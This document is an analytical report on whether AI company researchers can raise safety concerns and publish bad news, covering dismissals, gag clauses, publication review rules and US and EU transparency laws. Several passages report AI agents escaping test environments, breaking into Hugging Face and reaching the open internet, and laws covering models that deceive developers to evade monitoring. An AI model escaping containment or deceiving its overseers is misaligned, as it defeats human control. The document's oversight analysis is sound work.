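Google answered that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has removed the post-employment ban from contracts for new staff. It also said it encourages open discussion of safety and has internal channels for raising concerns. But IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) notes that existing contracts remain unchanged.

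A promise not to enforce a clause gives researchers some protection, but much less than deleting the clause would. Suppose a former researcher sees a 2% chance that Google will enforce the clause anyway, and expects a lawsuit to cost her £300,000. Criticising Google then has an expected cost of £6,000, and she probably gains nothing for herself. Many people would keep quiet. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one DeepMind employee as saying that "the reason is to basically intimidate people."

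The clause may instead be there because company lawyers reuse old contracts and nobody thought about what it meant for safety research. That explanation gets weaker once dozens of employees have complained. Google could release everybody from the clause with one letter, as OpenAI did with most of its former staff, rather than change thousands of contracts. If it is worried about former employees disparaging its products on behalf of a competitor, it could at least exempt criticism about safety and public harm.

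British law already protects some disclosures in the public interest, whatever the contract says. But an employee would have to work out whether her own criticism qualified, and if she needed to hire a lawyer first, she might decide not to post it.

Spider's Web fairly points out, in Google's favour, that criticising an employer does not make employees impartial. They may misjudge a risk or know only some of the facts. But Google can reply through its large communications department.

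### What researchers have made companies do

Some researchers have much more influence than these cases suggest. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices in September 2026. NPR reports that the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation, and that lawmakers took notice. Several of Coxon's colleagues endorsed the criticism while still working at Anthropic, which Curi calls a "remarkable show of internal solidarity". Curi does not mention any of them being punished.

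Coxon and the colleagues criticised Anthropic's practices, whereas OpenAI accused its three researchers of mishandling information, so these cases don't show that Anthropic tolerates dissent and OpenAI does not. OpenAI also tolerates a lot of public criticism from its staff. Frontier developers seem far more willing to let staff voice alarming opinions than share internal documents. They have good reasons, since documents can contain trade secrets or help hackers. But this is frustrating for the public, who hear that insiders are worried without seeing what worried them.

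In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, the largest show of opinion so far. The petition called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Wang had coined the term "pacing".

Signing a petition is safer when many others sign too. Suppose a company is willing to fire at most five people for signing. An employee who signs alone will probably lose her job, but among 394 signatories her risk is only about 1.3%. Most people would rather sign late than early, so organisers can help by keeping the names secret until enough people have signed.

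A petition signed by hundreds of employees can protect people who share a common opinion. It does much less for researchers with a finding that perhaps four people at the company know about, because their managers know exactly who ran the test. A petition can still help these researchers indirectly if it demands a general rule, such as publishing all the results of a certain kind of test. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made general demands in an open letter, asking AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements about risk and to create anonymous channels for reporting concerns.

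Staff pressure also seems to have changed company policy. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

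It is hard to say how much of the change came from staff. Employees have a reason to exaggerate their own influence, and OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company's policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash and to safety incidents. The Brockman case is the most convincing evidence of staff influence, because researchers had objected to that particular group. But the White House may have listened to the companies less as a result. One source close to the administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

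Staff pressure failed at Google. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months trying to get stronger restrictions into a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying the senior executive Jeff Dean over lunch, writing to the chief executive and proposing a framework that the company never evaluated. Managers had insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but it then quietly signed. About 600 employees had reportedly opposed the agreement (Kanchwala, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). Google has far more employees than OpenAI or Anthropic and earns most of its money from other products, so a few hundred unhappy AI staff may have less leverage there.

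### Who can afford to speak

A researcher's bargaining power depends on what the company would lose if they left. Curi's report covers elite scientists whom rivals would hire at once. An investor in OpenAI told Axios that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such scientists.

Even senior safety researchers may have less power than this suggests. A company risks falling behind if it loses someone who makes its models more capable, but some executives may be relieved when a safety researcher who keeps delaying launches threatens to leave. The three people OpenAI fired were all experienced. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Safety researchers' best protection may be colleagues in other teams who would leave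 in protest.

Junior researchers have less leverage than senior ones because they are easier to replace, have fewer savings and vested shares, and need references. A well-known scientist who loses a job after a dispute over safety may become more famous, but a 25-year-old whose employer accuses her of mishandling information may struggle to persuade anyone to trust her with secrets again. But she also has less money at stake than someone with millions of dollars in shares, and fewer family members may depend on her income.

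Researchers on work visas may also have to leave the country if they are fired. In the United States, people on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, usually have up to 60 days after losing their job to find a new employer willing to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave. A researcher fired for emailing METR might therefore have to take her children out of school and move to another continent, while a colleague who sent the same email but doesn't need a visa might lose only a few months' pay.

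Nobody appears to have measured how much these differences matter inside AI companies. Journalists mostly talk to people who are prominent enough to be interesting or secure enough to answer. Staff on visas could be absent from the news because they keep quiet more often or because they have fewer complaints, and readers can't tell which from the coverage.

A company that wants to hear from its less secure staff could make a mistake less damaging to them. For instance, when a dismissal involves contact with an evaluator, it could keep the employee on full pay for six months while an outsider reviews the decision. Visa holders would also remain employed during the review. This would cost very little compared with what frontier developers pay for researchers, though the company would have to cut off the employee's access to sensitive systems in the meantime.

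### How one dismissal can silence other people

The three researchers worried most about their former colleagues. Wang thought the message to everyone at OpenAI was that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She has a personal stake in this interpretation, but it could be correct even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for firing her.

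Suppose a researcher who works with an outside evaluator is 90% sure that her employer fires people only for genuine leaks, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it also fires people for getting too friendly with outsiders. She would expect an unexplained dismissal like these in 5% of years if it fires people only for leaks, and in 30% of years if it also fires them for friendliness. When one happens, she should raise her estimate that the company fires people for friendliness from 10% to 40%.

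Suppose a company that punishes friendliness toward evaluators fires one in ten of the staff who work with them, and a researcher's risk of dismissal for answering an evaluator frankly rises from 1% to 4%. If dismissal would cost her $1 million in unvested shares, her expected loss from frank answers rises from $10,000 to $40,000.

A clear explanation would prevent much of this. If the company had shown staff, for example, that a dismissed colleague had sold model files to a competitor, a researcher would have no reason to worry about discussing test results with METR. When the company gives no details, she has to guess which part of the colleague's behaviour was forbidden, and it is safest to assume that all of it was. The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The request is sensible whoever is right about the dismissals,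 and OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations.

Frightened staff usually still cooperate, but they may phone instead of writing, copy in a lawyer, or wait for approval before mentioning a half-finished result. Each precaution is easy to defend, but small increases in caution add up. Suppose a doubtful finding has to pass through three people to reach an evaluator. If each passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the evaluator 73% of the time. If each becomes only slightly more cautious and passes it on 80% of the time, that falls to 51%.

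Some caution is healthy, because a company has to be able to fire people who leak, and it will probably give evaluators less access if it cannot trust its staff around them. A harsh dismissal can also backfire by prompting more public criticism, as the letter and the publicity around it show. But the researchers who speak out in response are probably the most secure ones, so public criticism can increase while everyone else says less.

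Resignations can have a similar effect without frightening anybody. In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI were still there. He warned about groupthink among those who remained, because the majority and the company's incentives shape what counts as reasonable. Each worried researcher who leaves also puts the remaining ones in a smaller minority. OpenAI has since hired safety researchers, including the three it fired, so his count is out of date.

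It is hard to measure whether dismissals discourage staff from reporting problems. If staff send evaluators fewer warnings after a dismissal, they may be frightened, or they may have found fewer problems. At OpenAI, the dismissals also came within weeks of a major security incident and a promise of greater outside access, either of which could have changed how much staff reported. Comparing teams that work with outsiders against teams that don't, before and after the dismissals, would require the company's message logs. Employees might also change what they wrote if they knew someone was counting their messages.

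An anonymous survey is simpler, but people who are afraid of their employer may not believe that it is anonymous. Survey researchers address this by having each employee secretly flip a coin before answering a question such as whether they have held back a safety concern. Employees who get heads say "yes", and those who get tails answer truthfully, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether someone has held back a concern. If 60% say "yes", about 50 points come from people who got heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, and since 10 is a fifth of 50, about 20% of employees have held back a concern.

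This survey method makes the estimate less precise. In a safety team of 40, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 30 percentage points either way, so the survey would be nearly useless. With 400 employees, the margin falls to about 10 points, but most of them have probably never spoken to an evaluator.

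## What publication rules would let researchers report bad news?

Even a researcher who doesn't fear dismissal usually needs her employer's permission to publish. A manager who dislikes her paper can reject it, keep asking for changes or not reply. Campaigners want AI companies to replace this discretion with rules on when a company may object, on what grounds and for how long.

### Who is asking for what

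The movement for research transparency is loose, and its members want different things. Former employees mainly want staff to be free to talk about risks. Korbak and colleagues, the three researchers OpenAI fired, urged it to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. Some politicians have joined in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers.

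The evaluator METR has proposed that developers work with it to answer three questions for the public: whether training may be hiding worse misbehaviour than the known incidents reveal, whether a company's own AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access to models.

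Campaign groups have concentrated on whistleblowing. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI) began pressing AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* asked, at a minimum, for the full text, including whom the policy protects and how the company investigates reports. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, also wants companies to publish how often staff use these channels and what happens afterwards, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025). One company, which Koch did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

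Other critics think companies influence research well before anyone writes a paper. In *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research*, Varma (2026) argues that companies steer science through salaries, grants and access to data, so they rarely need to forbid anything. She wants more public money for research, which publication rules cannot provide.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

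The best-known set of demands is the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still there signed anonymously. The signatories argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share it, and that confidentiality agreements stop staff from disclosing it themselves.

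| What the signatories asked companies to promise | What companies have done since |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism about risk, and no threats to vested pay | OpenAI had dropped its standard clause days earlier. Google has removed its ban on criticism by former staff from new contracts only. |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels. OpenAI's leads to its own compliance team. |
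| Freedom to raise concerns about risk in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Staff at both companies do criticise them publicly, but OpenAI's written policy protects reports to authorities, not to the public. |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risk after other routes have failed | No frontier developer appears to have promised this. |

The fourth principle alarms companies most, but it has limits. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once a company had an adequate anonymous reporting process, should try it first. A company could therefore have prevented many public disclosures by creating such a process.

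OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) tells staff that they are always free to report concerns to an outside authority without telling the company first, but it lists media leaks as an example of misconduct. An appendix for staff in the European Union says that the law there may protect someone who goes public if, for example, the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. OpenAI's European staff therefore have something close to the fourth principle through EU law rather than through the company's own rules.

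This policy would also do little for a researcher whose paper OpenAI had blocked. She could report the harm she found to the compliance team, which would consult experts and might conclude that the right people had already considered it. OpenAI stresses that this process is not a formal investigation. It aims to acknowledge complaints of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but sets no such targets for safety concerns. Even if senior executives agreed with her, OpenAI could still refuse to publish the paper.

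OpenAI and Anthropic at least publish their whistleblowing policies. By AIWI's count, four of the six major AI companies do not. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, that it has a policy but keeps it private, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

### A harm found two weeks before launch

After Timnit Gebru left Google, Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Rules for Corporate AI Researchers* that many companies in practice keep the right to stop any paper when it suits them. Ng had submitted papers for review as an author and written review policies as a manager. He wanted researchers and companies to agree on clear expectations in advance and stick to them, so that nobody spends a year on a paper only to discover that it can't be published. He did not propose a list of rules.

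Six possible rules are easiest to judge with an example. Suppose a company plans to launch a chatbot on 15 March that remembers everything its users have told it. On 1 March, one of the company's psychologists finishes a trial with 4,000 people, half of whom had the memory feature. In that half, 120 people stopped seeing most of their friends, compared with 80 in the other half. If the feature had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If ten million people used the feature, the same difference would mean that 200,000 more of them stopped seeing most of their friends.

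If there are no rules, a bad result can go unpublished without anyone suppressing it. The psychologist's manager can call the result interesting and suggest repeating the trial after the launch. The second trial never gets funded, and a year later the psychologist is working on something else.

Under **publication by default**, the company gets a fixed period to review a paper, and the author may publish when it ends unless the company has objected. Universities often accept similar terms from corporate sponsors, who might get 30 to 90 days to check for confidential information. Under this rule, a manager can no longer block a paper by ignoring it. With a 30-day limit, the psychologist could publish on 31 March.

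That is 16 days after the launch, so the rule would not protect the first users. But it would influence how executives decide whether to launch, because they would know that customers and journalists will soon read the result and ask when the company learned of it. The company could also set a shorter limit, such as seven days, for findings about a product that already has a launch date. The paper could then come out a week before the launch.

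A deadline on its own can backfire. A lawyer with 40 papers on her desk and a week to read them will probably object to anything that looks risky.

**Named grounds for objecting.** The company may object only for reasons on a short list, such as security, trade secrets and users' privacy. This rule is meant to stop reviewers from softening the findings. A reviewer could remove a description of how the memory feature works, but could not ask for a more positive tone or replace "stopped seeing friends" with "changed their social habits".

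A company can stretch almost any list of grounds for objecting to a paper. It might claim, for instance, that the number of people in its trials is a trade secret. Requiring reviewers to identify the exact sentences they object to helps keep one secret from delaying the rest of the paper. An open-ended ground such as "appropriate context", which OpenAI uses in its programme for outside economists, would defeat the purpose of having a list.

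Poor quality is the hardest reason for blocking a paper to write a rule about. Ng has withdrawn papers he co-wrote because he thought they weren't good enough. A company can also reasonably object to having its name on bad science. But poor quality is also the easiest excuse for blocking an unwelcome paper. A fair compromise would let the company publish its criticism alongside the paper and leave the decision on quality to a journal's referees.

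One rule would require anyone who blocks or changes a paper to explain why in writing, and would let the author appeal to someone with no stake in the launch. Many of Canada's federal scientists work under a collective agreement with a weaker version of this rule. The government can refuse permission to publish, but must give written reasons if the author asks.

In the example, the head of product would have to write down why the public should not learn about the trial before 15 March. "It would hurt sales" would look bad in an email that a court might read, so she would have to give a better reason or allow publication. The written record would also help the company if it had a good reason, since the psychologist couldn't later claim that it had given none.

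Who judges complaints matters a great deal. In 2009 President Obama told US agencies that political officials should not suppress or alter scientific findings, and the agencies wrote scientific integrity policies in response. In May 2025 President Trump ordered them to have a senior appointee judge alleged violations, so a scientist may now have to take a complaint about political interference to a political appointee. An AI company that sent appeals to its chief executive would have the same problem. A panel with one member from the board, one from an unrelated research team and one from outside the company would be more convincing, provided it could rule within days.

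One rule would require researchers to enter each study in a **public register** before collecting any data, recording the question, the method and the expected end date. Later they would add the result or explain why they stopped. The best-known model is in medicine, where leading journals have generally refused since 2005 to publish a trial unless its organisers registered it before enrolling the first patient. Many organisers still report their results late or never, but outsiders can see which results are missing.

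The psychologist's January entry in the register might read, "Effect of memory on social contact, 4,000 users, ends 28 February." If no results had been published by June, a journalist could ask why. Of the six rules, only the register would let outsiders discover that the company had quietly dropped a study, though they could not use it to find studies that nobody started.

A register can also protect the company. If the company tests 20 harmless features and treats as a sign of harm any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, it should expect about one false alarm. Someone who leaks only that result can make the company look reckless, but the register would show the other 19 results.

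A registered study's title can reveal an unannounced product, so the company could file the entry with an outside body and keep it sealed until the launch. AI researchers also run too many small experiments each day to register them all. A sensible threshold might be any study that uses customers' data or takes more than a month of someone's time.

**Disclosure of funding and jobs.** Authors state who paid for the work, who employs them and whether they own shares in a company that the result could affect. This helps readers decide how much to trust a paper, but it doesn't change what the paper reports. In the example, disclosure would make readers trust the psychologist more, because she would be reporting something that could lower the value of her own shares.

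Transparency researchers have had to apply this rule to themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose. On the first page, the researchers noted that Kevin Klyman had taken a job at Google, one of the companies in the index. They said they had finalised the scores before he started and that a colleague had independently reviewed his contributions.

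An author who disagrees with the company's changes to a paper should be able to take her name off it, as Canada's agreement with its federal scientists allows. This stops the company from using her reputation to support a conclusion she rejects. The choice has to be the author's, because a company may also want names removed, as Google did when it told Gebru to take its employees' names off a paper that its managers disliked.

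If the company deleted the comparison between 120 and 80 people, the psychologist could withdraw her name, but the public still wouldn't learn about the harm. She would also lose credit for her work, which matters more early in a career. The rule would be more useful if the company had to print a note saying that an author had withdrawn over changes made in review.

If a company adopts only two of these rules, the deadline and the list of grounds are a good pair, because each fixes the other's main weakness. The register should probably come next, since missing studies are harder to detect than softened ones.

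### When publishing could do harm

Some findings should stay secret for a while. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) reports that the companies told the US government but did not publish their methods or say when they made the discoveries. The public also doesn't know which cryptography is affected. A rule that forced immediate publication could have given criminals a way to read other people's messages.

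The two companies still told the public that the weaknesses did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and that they would move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. Other organisations can do the same without knowing the details. But FORSMILE points out that outsiders cannot check the companies' claim that there is no imminent threat to the public. Publication rules could deal with such cases by making each security exemption expire after a few months unless the company persuades an independent expert that the danger remains.

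Publishing bad news can also help competitors. A paper on a flaw in a model may have to explain how the company trained it, which could save a competitor months of work. A security exemption wouldn't cover this, so companies reasonably want one for trade secrets too. A company that publishes alone gives away its methods and gets nothing back, but if every frontier developer has to publish, each also learns from the others. This is a good argument for an industry-wide rule, and it partly explains why companies don't adopt publication rules voluntarily.

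The strongest objection to compulsory disclosure is that it may discourage companies from looking for problems. Suppose a study costs $200,000 and would let a company fix problems early, which is worth $1 million to it on average. If the results stay private, the company should run the study. Now suppose it must publish them, and there is a 30% chance of an embarrassing result that would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and lost sales. The expected cost of publishing is then $1.5 million, which exceeds the study's net benefit of $800,000, so a company that cares only about money will cancel the study.

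Campaigners shouldn't dismiss the argument that disclosure rules discourage companies from studying their own products. Facebook made a similar argument when it said that confidentiality encouraged frank research on teenagers. But regulators and lawmakers could reduce the problem without letting companies hide results. A regulator could require certain studies, so companies couldn't cancel them. Lawmakers could also limit a company's liability for problems that it found and disclosed in good faith. Suppose a study had a 30% chance of an embarrassing result, and the limit cut the cost of that result from $5 million to $2 million. The expected cost would fall from $1.5 million to $600,000, which could make the study worth running again. However, people the product had already harmed might get less compensation.

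### Different readers, different amounts of detail

Much of the conflict disappears if publishing can mean giving different groups different amounts of information. In the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), Strauss and colleagues propose three levels of access to records of how people use high-risk AI products. Independent researchers would get limited samples, vetted auditors could search the records thoroughly, and regulators could securely obtain more detailed information. The records would include activity logs with random noise added so that nobody could identify individual users. Companies that took part in good faith would get some protection from lawsuits.

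For the chatbot trial, the company might publish the two rates and a description of the method. Approved researchers could analyse the 4,000 anonymised records to check whether, for example, lonely people had ended up in the memory group by chance. A regulator could read the conversations themselves. This would satisfy most objections about privacy and trade secrets while still warning users.

METR's June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, covers the information that outsiders need to see those risks. METR has since tried one way of publishing conclusions without all the evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might go rogue, and all four companies took part. METR told readers that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing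 important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can therefore rely on the conclusions without seeing the redacted material.

Tiers have a weakness because somebody has to decide who belongs in each one. If the company chooses the approved researchers, it can favour people who are unlikely to embarrass it. It may also restrict an awkward finding to the regulators' tier by calling it sensitive. The rules on named grounds and appeals would therefore need to apply to these decisions too.

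### How much companies disclose now

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic measure of what AI companies tell the public. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce it, and the latest edition came out in December 2025. They score each company's flagship model and its practices on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and who tested it; and 36 cover how people use it and what happens as a result.

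Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked each company to submit a report on its practices. Six of the 13, including Anthropic, didn't, so the researchers gathered the information themselves with some help from AI agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
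| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But IBM mainly sells to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do. Most of the well-known frontier developers are in the middle group. The researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a humiliating score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

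The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall looks worse than it was, partly because the researchers added four companies they had never scored before, which averaged less than 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49. The researchers also made several indicators harder to satisfy, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, so a company could lose points without becoming more secretive.

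Even so, some of the decline is probably real. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, while Amazon, which faced the same harder test, lost only two. AI21 Labs disclosed its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

Companies were especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their products after release. They disclosed more about their risk tests, but often not enough for anyone to repeat them. Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, calls on companies to start by publishing the computing power behind each model, a number they already have. She quotes Altman promising to be "extremely transparent" and Anthropic's chief executive,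 Dario Amodei, saying that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

The index is a less reliable guide to whether researchers can publish bad news. One indicator covers protection for whistleblowers, but none covers publication review or abandoned studies. A company could block every paper that made its products look harmful and still score well by describing its data and energy use in detail. Anthropic is in the middle group even though it has published many embarrassing findings about its own models.

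A company could fill this gap with little effort by reporting each year how many papers its researchers submitted for review, how many it delayed for more than 30 days, and how many it changed or blocked for each reason. A low share of blocked papers might only mean that staff had learned which subjects to avoid. But if the share blocked for "trade secrets" jumped from 2% to 15% in the year of a big launch, the company's board would have good reason to ask to see the papers.

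## What does the law require companies to disclose, and whom does it protect?

A company can drop a voluntary publication rule when it becomes inconvenient, so campaigners have also turned to lawmakers. The resulting laws mostly deal with catastrophes, so they protect a researcher who thinks a model could help someone build a weapon much more than one who thinks it is making teenagers lonely.

California was the first American state to act. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, takes effect on the same day. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI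 Safety Law* (2026) explains that some of its duties, including the yearly outside audit, begin only in January 2028. The duty to publish a safety framework also starts then. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers in August 2026.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
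|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
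| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Its own section | None of its own | Its own section | Through a separate EU directive |

### What companies have to publish

In all three states, the heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a very powerful model but little revenue is exempt from most of these duties.

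In California, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of models it runs internally. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can publish these summaries in a system card. The developer must follow its own framework, and can now be fined for breaking voluntary promises it makes there.

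The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition. A chatbot that worsened depression in a million users would not meet it, because the harm would come from separate conversations rather than a single incident.

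SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company would break this rule if it invented a test result, but almost certainly not if it called a risk "low" when its own researchers preferred "medium". And since the company has to publish only summaries, it can leave out details that would worry a careful reader.

A company must publish a report on a model only once it makes the model available to others. If it uses a model only internally, as Anthropic did with Model 2, it instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks, normally every three months. An earlier draft of the law would have made such assessments public, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The lack of public reports on internal models is a serious gap, because the most capable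 models may spend months inside a company before anyone else can test them.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They may not redact a passage just because it is embarrassing, but nobody outside the company checks redactions before publication, so a manager who calls such a passage a trade secret will probably get away with it unless somebody complains.

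### Which accidents count

The three states define a "critical safety incident" almost identically. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and theft of a model, or loss of control over one, that leads to death or injury. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

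Few of the accidents that have alarmed people in 2026 clearly had to be reported under the law. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, nobody was reported dead or injured. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if the agents had used deception against OpenAI itself, and exploiting a software flaw may not count as deception. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who support outside review, argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public learned of this break-in, and of similar ones by Anthropic's models, only because the companies chose to disclose them.

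The deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident. Anthropic took about three months to notice that its models had reached the open internet. Even if the law had covered that incident, those months would not have counted toward the deadline. If a company misses an incident because it never reads its logs, it doesn't have to report it, although it may be breaking a promise in its framework to look for such incidents.

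The reports go to officials, and all three states exempt them from public records laws. The public will get anonymised yearly summaries instead, starting in California in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Keeping a report confidential is reasonable when it describes a security hole the company has not yet fixed, but less so when the incident is old. Because the summaries won't name companies, they won't help customers tell a careful developer from a careless one.

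### Europe's broader rules

The EU's AI Act covers more than the American laws. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, so the term covers more than disasters with 50 victims. The Act presumes a model could pose such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

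The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. According to *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo, following the Code gives a developer more legal certainty but does not conclusively prove that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by September 2025, while xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign. Under the Code, a company should give the AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk, including the results of independent evaluations or an explanation of why there are none. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

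The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. A regulator may therefore read a result by a researcher in Europe that her colleagues at a university have never heard of.

The EU's fines are far larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million for a single violation in California. California's original maximum of $10 million would still have been small for such a company. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty in California, and executives there probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

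### Outside review becomes law, slowly

*AI Audits* recounts that lawmakers in California and New York both removed mandatory audits from their bills before passing them. Illinois restored the requirement in its own law, which appears to be the transparency bill that Curi reported OpenAI had backed.

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own framework and the law's other transparency rules. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes.

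The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules, the methods used and the quality of the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The state's copy is also redacted, so officials have to rely on the company's judgement about what they may see. A company that refuses to hire an auditor faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation.

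California's version is much less strict. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as a framework for independent audits. SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and requires a state agency to set criteria, by January 2028, for designating "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

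Companies might still hire auditors to look responsible or to help defend a lawsuit. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit as evidence but can't treat it as settling the case. Under an earlier draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Dropping this presumption was wise, because it would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

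AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out "covered" audits after that, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Covered audits are those that check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A group such as METR could therefore probably keep testing models for dangerous behaviour without registering. OpenAI announced its support for both bills on the day Newsom signed them.

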